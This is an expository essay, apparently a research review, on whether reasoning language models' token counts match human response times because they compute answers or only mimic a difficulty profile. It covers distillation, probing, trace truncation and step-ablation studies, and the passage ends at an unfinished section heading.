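The form of some problems shows how hard they are, so a model might recognise a difficult syllogism and write more without searching any further for the answer. Arthur therefore turned to abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation when the evidence isn't conclusive. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the people there "had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether this was because Alec jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the problem doesn't show how hard the choice is.

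The study used 160 such problems, with 120 people answering 40 each. Longer problems took people longer, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and response time. Arthur removed this effect by subtracting the part of each response time and token count that problem length predicted, then correlating the remainders.

| Model | Correlation after controlling for length |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.55 |
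| gpt-oss-20b | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

All eight correlations were statistically reliable. DeepSeek-V3, which Arthur asked to think step by step, had the lowest correlation, but it wasn't reliably different from R1's. The advantage of reasoning training is therefore uncertain here, and it was modest in the original study.

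Random variation may have hidden part of the match. Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b on each problem 25 times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and averaged the token counts. The correlation with people's response times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For Qwen3-32B it rose from 0.23 to 0.32, while R1's smaller increase could have been chance. People's response times are also noisy. After allowing for that noise, the best model accounted for 35% of the variance that a model could explain.

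People and models also struggled with the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 solved, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers should rarely be wrong. This is a good argument against recall of whole answers. But people did no better than guessing on the problems that R1 missed, so some of those problems may have had debatable answers.

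Removing the formal cues leaves other cues in place. Two explanations may look equally plausible at first reading, and a model could have learned to write more whenever that happens. A scenario can also be hard because it is unlike those that people and models have met before. Both would then slow down, but as an effect of access. These problems also have no agreed procedure, so the token counts can't be compared with a number of steps. The study extends the match to a new kind of reasoning but doesn't show that computation explains it.

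### People give up and models continue

A correlation across problems also does not show what happens within each problem. Han-yu Wang separated the two relationships by reanalysing the data released by de Varda and colleagues, along with the human data from the original experiments. On 400 ARC puzzles, the reasoning models' token counts rose only weakly with people's response times, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

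Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. The comparison matters because harder puzzles take longer and also lead to more failures, which can make failure look slow even if no one spends longer on the attempts that fail. The regression gave every puzzle its own baseline:

log duration = solver's baseline + puzzle's baseline + *β* × success

Success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a positive *β* means that successful attempts last longer. Fitting people and models separately gave these results:

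| Task | People's successful attempts, compared with failed ones | Models' successful attempts, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not statistically reliable) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC, people who solved a puzzle had usually spent longer on it than people who failed, while models wrote more when they failed. The human pattern does not show up in the raw averages, because people solve easier puzzles faster and more often. People's edit records suggest that some of those who failed gave up early, while others worked hard. The median number of edits was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

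In relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. In a joint analysis of the 58 problems the groups shared, people's successful attempts were still longer, but the models' were about 39% shorter. The models' result reversed because the joint analysis used the same baseline for both groups on each problem, and most of the data behind those baselines came from people. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to decide which analysis describes the models better.

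Each model attempted each ARC puzzle only once, so the analysis compares models that solved a puzzle with other models that failed it. It can't show that a given model writes more on its failed attempts than on its successful ones.

Wang suggests that people and models may differ in how they value further work. In this account, a solver should continue as long as the following is above zero:

value of continuing = expected improvement in the answer − cost of the extra work

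A person who sees no way forward on a puzzle may decide that more time isn't worth it. A model may continue because it still rates another step as promising, or because training rewarded length itself. Failed ARC traces contained more hesitant phrases such as "wait" than successful traces of the same length, and failed relational traces were more repetitive.

The ARC token counts come mostly from failures. Of the puzzles with a scorable answer, DeepSeek-R1 failed 237 of 298 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400. Their token counts therefore mainly show how long the models continued without finding the answer, as on the largest puzzles in Shojaee and colleagues' study. People's response times could rise on the same puzzles because those who solved them needed longer. The two measures can thus rise together even though they record different things.

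### Matching an ambiguous measure

Even a perfect match would leave a more basic difficulty. Suppose that people compute the answers to a set of problems, so their response times depend on the number of steps, *s*. Suppose also that a model only retrieves its answers, so its token counts depend on how hard each answer is to recall, *r*. If longer problems are also rarer, *s* and *r* might have a correlation of 0.8. If *s* accounts for 70% of the variance in response times and *r* accounts for 70% of the variance in token counts, with the rest unrelated noise, the human-model cost correlation will be:

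√0.7 × 0.8 × √0.7 = 0.56

This is almost exactly the average that de Varda and colleagues found within tasks, although in this example the people compute every answer and the model computes none. The figure would be the same if the model computed every answer and the people computed none. It would also be the same if both computed and the number of steps accounted for 56% of the variance in each measure, or if both retrieved and difficulty of recall accounted for that much. We therefore can't use the correlation to tell which of these four cases we have.

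If we knew how people solve the problems, we could rule out two of the four, but psychologists don't agree on how people solve even sums as small as 3 + 2. So a model whose token counts matched the Geneva students' response times would match a pattern that has no agreed explanation.

The match is more informative when other evidence has established how people solve the task. Beginners at alphabet arithmetic, for example, count through the letters, so a model whose token counts rose with their response times would be matching a known computation. The model could still be recalling its answers, though, if problems with larger numbers were rarer in its training data.

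## Can a model show the profile without doing the computation?

Ned Block's machine could match a person's response times only if its programmers stored a delay with every answer. A language model wouldn't need stored delays, because it could use a difficulty cue, a surface feature that lets a solver guess how hard a problem is without solving it. If the model recalled its answer and the cue determined how much it wrote, its token counts would be a case of mimicry, in which one process produces the cost profile expected of another.

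The simplest mimic recalls the answer, reads the cue in the prompt, and writes filler in proportion before it answers. Suppose it follows this rule:

tokens = 100 + 50 × cue

In this example, the cue puts six problems in roughly the right order but swaps two pairs of neighbours:

| Steps the problem needs | Cue | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 | 150 |
| 3 | 3 | 250 |
| 4 | 5 | 350 |
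| 5 | 4 | 300 |
| 6 | 6 | 400 |

The cue correlates at 0.89 with the number of steps. So does the token count, because multiplying the cue by 50 and adding 100 doesn't affect a correlation. Fitting the cost equation to these problems would give a *b* of about 44 tokens per step, although the mimic carried out none of the steps.

Real models have access to cues to difficulty that are about this accurate. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a model's internal activations, on 60 models. On competition mathematics problems, the probes' predictions correlated at about 0.88 with human ratings of difficulty. This shows that the information is present, but not that models use it to set the length of their traces. The predictions may also draw on more than surface features, because a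 model can do a lot of computation in its first pass over a problem.

Wang distinguishes difficulty registration, or sensitivity to how hard a problem is, from deliberation allocation, or distributing further work once the difficulty is apparent. The mimic registers difficulty but does not allocate any deliberation in response.

### Two syllogisms of the same length

A syllogism gives two premises and asks what follows from them. Here are two examples:

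- All bakers are artists. Some chemists are bakers.
- All bakers are artists. No chemists are bakers.

The two sets of premises have eight words each and differ in only one. The first implies that some chemists are artists. If there are any bakers, the second implies that some artists are not chemists, because the bakers are artists and none of them is a chemist.

People find the second form far harder. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) cites a review of six studies in which people got the first form right 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) gives 3% as the success rate for the second form with its premises in the opposite order. Most people wrongly conclude that no chemists are artists.

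A mimic could write more about the second example just by responding to the one word that changed, though a solver who works out both answers might well write more about it too, if only to reject the tempting conclusion. Syllogisms have only 64 possible pairs of premises, so a model could store a conclusion for each, along with the percentage of people who get it wrong. If it wrote ten tokens per percentage point, it would write 100 tokens for the first example and 990 for the second. It would still have to put the bakers, artists and chemists into the stored conclusion, but that takes the same work in both cases.

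Controlling for prompt length wouldn't detect this mimic, because the two prompts are equally long. But Arthur's abductive problems remove the cue, since their form doesn't show how hard they are.

People's response times on syllogisms seem to depend on whether they do the logic. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people told to judge by logic took 11.8 seconds on complex syllogisms and 9.7 seconds on simple ones. When told to judge whether the conclusion was believable, they took 8.3 and 8.2 seconds. A model that mimicked the effect of complexity by responding only to the form of the premises would write more on complex syllogisms under both instructions.

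### What do students copy from a teacher?

Distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, is close to an experiment on whether a model can mimic the profile without doing the computation. Training exposes the smaller model, called the student, to the lengths of the larger model's traces on different problems, but doesn't reward it for finding the answers itself.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied 14 models on six of the tasks that de Varda and colleagues had used. The models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, six student models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and instruction-tuned versions of the six Qwen and Llama models that those students were built from. The first half of the paper's title refers to someone who tried to copy how people walked in the city of Handan and forgot their own way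 of walking.

| Models | Average correlation with people's response times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 96% |
| Six students | 0.34 | 90% |
| Six instruction-tuned counterparts | 0.53 | 86% |

The students learned to write traces about as long as R1's, with a similar spread of lengths, but their long traces were on different problems. Within tasks, their token counts correlated with R1's at only 0.32. The counterparts, which had not trained on R1's traces, correlated slightly more, at 0.39, though this difference could be chance.

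This result counts against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If R1's profile came only from training on worked solutions that were longer for harder problems, student models trained on some 800,000 examples from R1 should have acquired much the same profile. They became more accurate than their counterparts, but their token counts matched people's response times less well. A problem-by-problem match with people's response times is therefore harder to obtain by imitation than long traces are, so it has some value as evidence.

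The evidence isn't strong. The difference between the students and R1 only just reached statistical significance. The counterparts had their own additional training, so they don't exactly match the students before distillation. Hu and colleagues also counted the tokens in the counterparts' whole responses rather than just a trace. Failed attempts could account for some of the drop too, since a student may write at length on problems it can't solve, and the smallest student solved only 47% of the intuitive problems.

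Other experiments confirm that models easily learn a general habit of writing more. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, trained copies of one model on problems of similar difficulty but with traces of different lengths. On the same test, the copy trained on 12,000-token traces averaged 4,716 tokens per correct answer, while the copy trained on 1,500-token traces averaged 2,148. The copy trained on longer traces was also about five percentage points more accurate, so the extra text may not all have been filler.

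Students can even end up writing more than their teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own traces and the teacher scores every token. *Muted Distillation* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a small Qwen model to answer questions about a large collection of documents. The student's output rose from 24,400 tokens per task to 36,000, while the teacher used only 19,900. Nearly all the growth in the student's reasoning came from tokens to which the teacher and student assigned similar probabilities, so training did not discourage them.

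Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth to how the teacher responded to unfinished reasoning. When the teacher was given part of the student's trace, it tended to extend the trace rather than conclude it, and became about twice as likely to use words such as "wait". When the researchers hid the traces from the teacher, the student wrote only 15,600 tokens per task and was slightly more accurate. Training can therefore add a lot of text that a model doesn't need, though this experiment doesn't show that the extra text increased with task difficulty.

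### A multiplier that applies only to averages

Hu and colleagues also claim that the students multiply their original output by a constant of about 2.44, however complex the problem. The figure comes from an index of inefficiency:

index = average token count / accuracy

The researchers plotted each student's index against its counterpart's and fitted a straight line constrained to pass through the origin. The slope was 2.44 and the correlation between the two indices was 0.92, apparently across only six pairs of models.

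The index divides by accuracy, so with the average accuracies of 90% and 86%, 2.44 implies that the students wrote roughly 2.6 times as much. The line also had to pass through zero, so the fit assumes a proportional increase rather than, say, a fixed number of extra tokens.

A more serious limitation is that averages don't show what happened on individual problems. Suppose a counterpart writes 100 tokens on an easy problem and 300 on a hard one, while the student writes 600 and 376. The averages are 200 and 488, a ratio of exactly 2.44, but the student writes more on the easy problem than on the hard one.

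The correlations in the same paper show that the students lengthened some traces proportionally more than others. As with the effort setting, multiplying every trace length by the same factor would have left the correlation with response times at 0.53, but it fell to 0.34.

### Does a model set the length in advance?

A model that mimics the profile needs an estimate of difficulty before it starts writing. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such an estimate in QwQ-32B and several models distilled from R1. They recorded each model's activations at the marker that opens the reasoning trace and trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens would follow. On new problems from MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the predictions correlated with the actual token counts at above 0.8, and at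 0.84 in the paper's main example.

Sheng and colleagues then subtracted the average activations for the easiest level from those for each harder level. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction and grew with difficulty. Adding a small amount of this difference to a model's activations lengthened its traces, and subtracting some shortened them, mainly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the trace.

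A model could mimic the profile by adjusting its chance of ending the trace at each token, without counting tokens. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the trace will average 1,000 tokens, and halving the chance doubles the average. Models can apparently also keep count, since *LARFT* (2026) reports that a running total of the text's length can be read from a model's second layer onwards.

However, predicting the length of the work doesn't replace doing it, just as a removal firm that estimates how long a move will take still has to carry the furniture. A correlation of 0.84 also leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may depend on what the model finds as it writes.

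Shortening the traces helps to distinguish the two cases. Doing so generally made the models less accurate, so at least some of the text was useful. But much of the trace behaved like the mimic's filler on the easiest level of MATH and on a general knowledge test, where Sheng and colleagues could remove many of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

Four of the models in this experiment were among the student models that Hu and colleagues tested. Their trace lengths were predictable in advance but matched people's response times poorly. This may be because a rough cue is enough to separate easy competition problems from hard ones, while matching people on 32 similar syllogisms takes a much finer cue. So a model can set its trace length in advance without having a humanlike profile.

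*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) offers some evidence against an explanation based only on advance estimates. It compared reasoning models with matched ordinary models on programming, mathematics and school test questions. On the programming problems, a probe could predict difficulty from the prompt about equally well in both kinds of model, but difficulty was much more closely related to how activations changed during writing in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones. Reasoning training therefore seems to do more than improve the first estimate. However, the difference was weak on MATH, where Sheng and colleagues found their advance signal.

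### Longer because they are wrong

Token counts can also rise with difficulty without any cue. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens whenever it gets a problem right and 6,000 whenever it gets one wrong, however many steps the problem needs. It will average 2,400 tokens on problems it solves 90% of the time, 4,000 on those it solves half the time, and 5,600 on those it solves 10% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can push models towards this pattern, because DeepSeek's formula divides by answer length and so penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen model trained with the formula tended to write longer wrong answers than right ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers became much shorter. Traces still grew at first as the model improved, so the bias explains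 only part of the growth. With the original formula, they kept growing after improvement slowed.

The same bias can also shorten traces. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes a newer method in which correct answers come to dominate training, and the bias towards short correct answers then shortens responses. Two models may therefore have different token-count profiles because of a detail in their training formulas.

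Researchers can largely avoid this issue by comparing only correct answers. The issue also can't explain much of R1's match with people on the six tasks in Hu and colleagues' study, because R1 solved at least 89% of the problems in each task. It could more plausibly explain the match on the ARC puzzles, most of which R1 failed.

### Training that ties length to difficulty

Some developers now deliberately link trace length to difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty for long correct answers that increases with how often the model solves the problem. In its simplest form, the penalty is nine times as large for a problem the model solves 90% of the time as for one it solves 10% of the time. The method in *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) similarly favours short answers on easy problems and more exploration on hard ones. It was developed partly because models wrote less on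 problems they never solved than on problems they solved a fifth of the time.

Other methods have the model choose a length at the start. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained the smallest model distilled from R1 to begin each response with one of three words, which committed it to answering quickly, reasoning briefly or reasoning at length. A correct answer in the quick mode earned up to 1.3 points, with fewer points for longer answers, while a correct answer in the long mode always earned one point. During training, answers in the two shorter modes counted as wrong if they exceeded the mode's length limit.

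The model learned to choose the quick mode mostly for the easiest level of MATH problems and the long mode mostly for the hardest, although the researchers never gave it the difficulty levels. Its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. In a model like this, a single token written before any reasoning accounts for much of the cost profile.

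*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) also places the choice at the start of the trace. It measures difficulty by how much more often the model succeeds with reasoning than without it. This is close to the benefit of computation that Russek and colleagues measured in chess.

Kassenaar and colleagues' method failed on Countdown, a game in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and writing more didn't help with the problems the model couldn't solve. Within 50 training steps, the model was choosing the same mode for every problem.

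The failure suggests why rewards for correct answers wouldn't normally produce a model that only mimics the profile. If extra text never makes a right answer more likely, these rewards don't favour writing more of it on hard problems. So unless the training formula itself favours length, a trace that lengthens with difficulty is a sign that longer traces helped on some problems during training.

The extra tokens a model writes on a harder problem may not help it solve that problem. A model might learn to write more on hard-looking problems when it has to work out the answers, and continue to do so after it has learned to recall some of them. Its token counts on those problems would then still rise with difficulty, even though it no longer computes the answers.

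### Writing after the answer has settled

Large reasoning models sometimes write more than they seem to need to reach an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as the models wrote. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before it appeared in the text. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions that needed several steps, it saved up to 30%.

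The mimic's trace is filler on every problem, so removing the filler would leave no profile. In these two models, however, the removable share was smaller on the harder questions. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question and 5,000 on a hard one, and the removable shares are the full 80% and 30%. The model would then write 200 tokens before its answer settles on the easy question and 3,500 on the hard one. The hard question would take 17.5 times as many tokens as the easy one, compared with five times as many in the full traces.

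## Which further tests can tell the two apart?

Most of the response times and token counts discussed so far come from people and models solving problems in their own way. Experimenters can also intervene, for example by telling people which strategy to use or by interrupting them before they finish. Some of these interventions should affect retrieval and computation differently, even when the two take equally long.

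### Assigning a strategy

People tend to retrieve the answers to easy problems and work out the hard ones, so retrieval may look faster partly because the problems were easier. Robert Siegler and Patrick Lemaire developed the choice/no-choice method to avoid this bias. Each person solves some problems however they like and others with one required strategy, as *Age-Related Differences of Individuals’ Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* explains. The method also relies less on people's reports of their strategies, which may not be valid for fast, automatic processes, according to *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*.

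If people follow the instructions, larger problems should slow them a lot when they are told to count and very little when they are told to retrieve. Someone whose response times are the same when free to choose a method as when told to count is probably counting.

Hubber, Gilmore and Cragg (2014), in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, asked 35 adults to add by retrieval, by counting and by decomposition. Decomposition means splitting a sum into easier parts, such as solving 7 + 6 by adding 3 to reach 10 and then adding the other 3. Half the problems included a two-digit number, as in 12 + 6. The two-digit problems slowed people most when they counted, less when they used decomposition and least when they retrieved the answer.

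Even when told to retrieve answers, people were reliably slower on the larger problems. Larger sums may be harder to recall, or some people may have worked them out instead. The researchers left out one participant who took far longer to "retrieve" answers than to count. Instructions to retrieve can also make people guess. In *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017), adults were right about 90% of the time when they had to retrieve and about 96% when they had to count.

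The method can't settle the dispute over 3 + 2. If adults count small sums automatically and notice only the result, they may go on counting when an experimenter tells them to retrieve.

### Loading working memory

A second task that occupies working memory, which holds and updates information for a short time, should slow counting more than retrieval. Someone who counts on from seven has to keep track of the running total and the number of counts left, while someone who recalls the answer has only one step. The delay should also grow with the number of counts.

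Hubber and colleagues had people add while boxes on the screen turned red one at a time. In the easy version, people clicked when a particular box turned red. In the hard version, they clicked when the red square returned to the box it had just left, so they had to remember its recent positions. Both versions required people to do two things at once, so the difference between them shows the effect of the memory load. The load slowed counting more than retrieval or decomposition.

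Cragg and colleagues used the same task, and a spoken one, with 122 children and adults. They concluded that the memory load affected all three strategies to a similar extent. They had no clear explanation for why their result differed from the earlier one, but part of the answer may be how each study measured a delay. Hubber and colleagues compared times in milliseconds, while Cragg and colleagues compared their logarithms, which show proportional changes. The adults' average times with the red boxes in the later study fit either conclusion:

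| Strategy | Easy version | Hard version | Delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2,449 ms | 2,992 ms | 543 ms | 22% |
| Decomposition | 1,675 ms | 2,042 ms | 367 ms | 22% |
| Retrieval | 1,035 ms | 1,303 ms | 268 ms | 26% |

The delay for counting is twice the delay for retrieval, but the percentage increase is slightly smaller. A distraction that made every mental process 20% slower would produce a similar pattern, so a longer delay alone doesn't show that counting needs working memory more than retrieval does.

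The effect of problem size is more informative. The load made counting and decomposition less accurate only on problems with a two-digit number, but it made retrieval less accurate on both small and large problems. This fits the idea that a load does more damage when there are more steps to track. However, people made few mistakes when counting small sums, which left less room to detect an effect.

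### Forcing an early response

Interrupting people can reveal what they have worked out so far. In *Dissociable cognitive strategies for sensorimotor learning*, people tried to move a cursor to a target, but it landed up to 90 degrees to one side, so they had to aim in a different direction on the next attempt. They could work out the new direction by mentally rotating their aim, or recall one they had stored.

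If people have to move before they finish rotating, they should aim somewhere between the target and the correct direction. If they are recalling, they should aim in one of the stored directions. When the experimenters limited the time for mental rotation, people aimed between the target and the correct direction.

Individual trials are more informative than averages here, as they are with adults who occasionally count, because averages would hide the difference between recall and rotation. Suppose the stored directions are 20 and 80 degrees. A person who recalls each equally often will aim at 50 degrees on average without ever choosing that direction, while a person interrupted partway through a rotation might aim at 50 degrees every time.

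Forced responses would be harder to interpret for addition problems. A person solving 5 + 3 by counting up from 5 might answer 7 if interrupted after two counts, but in Siegler's account 7 is also a wrong answer that memory links to this sum. A better test would vary the time allowed. Someone who is counting should tend to answer 6, then 7, then 8 as the deadline gets later, but there is no reason to expect that order if the errors come from competing answers in memory.

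### Stopping a model partway

Researchers can interrupt a reasoning model by cutting its trace short and making it answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, gave the partial trace back to the model, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer option.

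On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the models answered 31–42% correctly without a reasoning trace and 49–73% with the full trace. Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace, so the models' answers could not all have been determined at the start.

Average accuracy can rise smoothly even if the answer to each question becomes available suddenly, because this can happen at a different point in each trace. Interrupting a model can also distort its answer. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, became less accurate when it received the last tenth of its trace, because formatting commands in the text biased it towards option A.

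To check whether the models used the content of their traces, Ballon and colleagues replaced the traces with other text of the same length. Across both benchmarks, the real traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. Random tokens changed it by no more than about four points. Traces from different questions made little difference or lowered accuracy by up to 18 points. Real traces with their tokens shuffled raised accuracy by up to 11 points.

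These results count against the idea that the whole trace is padding, since padding from another question should work about as well. But they don't distinguish a trace that computes the answer from one that helps the model recall facts. A model that lists the kings of Nepal to find the tenth also reaches the answer late in the trace and needs a list for the right country.

### Comparing runs at the same length

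A token count also depends on how long a model continues after reaching the answer. Two runs might both reach the answer after 500 tokens, but one might stop at 600 and the other at 2,000. Researchers can separate progress from stopping by checking whether each run has reached the answer after the same number of tokens.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared finished low- or medium-effort traces from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b with high-effort traces cut to the same length. The low- and medium-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. At a limit of 512 tokens, however, most of the advantage came from lower-effort runs that had already finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were smaller and mixed, so the overall advantage may not mean that each token at lower effort contributed more to the answer.

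The researchers also told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median trace on the science questions only slightly, from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. An instruction to be concise and give an early answer had a larger effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of general questions. After 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5% with the instruction and 59.7% without it. Much of this gain came from runs finishing earlier, but accuracy was 2.7 points higher with the instruction even when neither run had finished.

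Comparisons at equal lengths need to include the finished runs. After 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-14B was still writing on only 18.7% of its runs at the science questions, and these were probably the hardest. A researcher who looked only at unfinished runs might conclude that extra tokens had stopped helping.

These comparisons can remove much of the effect of a model's stopping habits from the cost profile. A researcher could count only the tokens a model needs before its forced answers become reliably correct, rather than all the tokens it produces. This would better measure how much text is necessary, but the text could still be helping the model to recall.

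### Altering and deleting steps

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the numbers in each step of a model's reasoning trace and checked how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. Quanta Magazine reports that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers.

For each step, they cut the trace immediately after it and asked for an answer. They did this with the original step and with an altered one, first leaving the earlier steps intact and then altering those too. The score for a step is:

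score = ½ × (|*A* − *B*| + |*C* − *D*|)

*A* is the model's confidence in its eventual answer with the original step, and *B* is its confidence with the step altered, both with the earlier steps intact. *C* and *D* are the same two values with the earlier steps altered. If *A* is 0.90 and *B* is 0.88, the step hardly matters when the earlier steps are intact. If *C* is 0.40 and *D* is 0.10, the step can partly make up for errors in the earlier steps. Its score is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16.

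On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 30% of those written by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these low-scoring steps were checks that the models appeared to ignore. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer.

These percentages probably overstate how much of a trace a model could do without. In He and colleagues' rotation problem, a model that has to answer after three of 16 rotations can only guess the final orientation, whether or not its third entry is right. That entry would score close to zero even though every later entry depends on it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tended to score higher.

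Deleting steps from a finished trace has a similar weakness. Nemotron3-Super-120B was almost as accurate without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but the remaining steps may have contained results that the deleted ones helped produce.

Training a model to write without the low-scoring steps is a stronger test. After training on shortened traces, the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and was still right 88% of the time. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but these figures give one third.) The model could therefore do without about a third of its text, although it may have moved some of the work into its individual passes.

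### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam and colleagues went further by training models on examples that each gave a maze, the trace of an A* search through an unrelated maze, and then the correct route through the first maze. The model could learn the form of a search from these examples, but the search steps contained no information about the maze it had to solve.

On new Wilson mazes, a model trained only on routes solved 10.0%. The model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on irrelevant traces solved 83.3%, even though none of its traces was a valid search of the maze. After reinforcement learning, the model with irrelevant traces solved 99.5% and the one with correct traces solved 89.6%. Irrelevant traces had a larger advantage among models trained on random-wall grids. When these models were tested on caves made by random walks, the one trained on irrelevant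 traces solved 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces solved 62.1%.

There are too many possible mazes for the models to have stored whole solutions, so they must have worked out at least part of each route without using the steps in the text. The trace may have helped as filler does. But this training did not link the length of a trace to the difficulty of its maze, so a model could compute its answers even if its token counts were unrelated to the number of steps in a search.

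In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, traces from other questions were useless or harmful. Those models had learned to use traces about the question being asked, and were given mismatched ones only during the test. The maze models had learned from the start that the content was irrelevant. So a model can depend on the content of its trace, but good performance with a long trace doesn't show that it does.

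### Measuring effort inside the model

Measurements of a model's activations might detect work that its text doesn't show. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* treats the activations at one layer as a path, with a new point each time the researchers sample the trace. The directness of the path is:

directness = distance from first point to last / total length of the path

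Longer traces have less direct paths for purely mathematical reasons. If each step went in a random direction, directness would be roughly 1/√*n* after *n* steps, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Harder problems produce longer traces, so at first their paths seemed less direct. When the researchers removed the effect of length, harder problems had more direct paths.

On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for matched ordinary models. But on logic problems about whether a set of conditions can all be true, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.24, so this pattern doesn't depend on training in reasoning. The measure of difficulty was how often 32 models solved each problem, which combines the number of steps with unfamiliarity, so a change in the path could come from either.

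Another measure is how many layers a model needs to settle on each token. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, used the activations at every layer to calculate which token the model would predict if it stopped there. They counted a token as a "deep-thinking token" if the prediction came close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). Common words such as "and" often settled early, while the number after an equals sign settled late. In one trace, the answer 13 settled at an earlier layer when the model repeated it.

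Across eight model versions and four sets of problems, the share of deep-thinking tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. The average for token count was −0.59, so longer traces tended to be less accurate. There were exceptions, including one Qwen model with a correlation of −0.66 between deep-thinking tokens and accuracy. The correlations were also calculated from averages over five groups of responses, which can inflate them, as in Davidson's study.

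This measure gives less weight to predictable filler than a plain token count does, but it was designed to predict accuracy, not to identify computation. A token may settle late either because the model is adding two numbers or because it is recalling an obscure name.

### Finding the answer before the trace ends

Probes can show when information about the final answer becomes available inside a model. Boppana and colleagues' probes found the answers to easy questions early in the trace. They also had a second language model read the trace and look for a stated answer. On harder science questions, the probes of DeepSeek-R1 and the second model both started near chance and improved together. Probes of the smallest model distilled from R1 started near chance even on the easy questions, so the same question may require a trace in one model but not in another.

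A probe can sometimes predict a decision even earlier, before the model has written any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for decisions about whether to call an external tool. Changing the activations along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its trace. The early signal was therefore part of the cause of the decision.

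*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that had to decide whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the trace, a probe predicted the decision little better than a program given only the input text. At the end of the trace, the probe's score rose from below 0.7 to 0.976 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But as the paper points out, a probe at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written.

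If a probe can read the answer at the start, the model might have recalled it or computed it in a single pass. An answer that appears late might follow a calculation or a long attempt to recall a fact. Probes can identify text written after the answer has settled, but they can't show how the model found the answer.

### Lookup and calculation in the same sum

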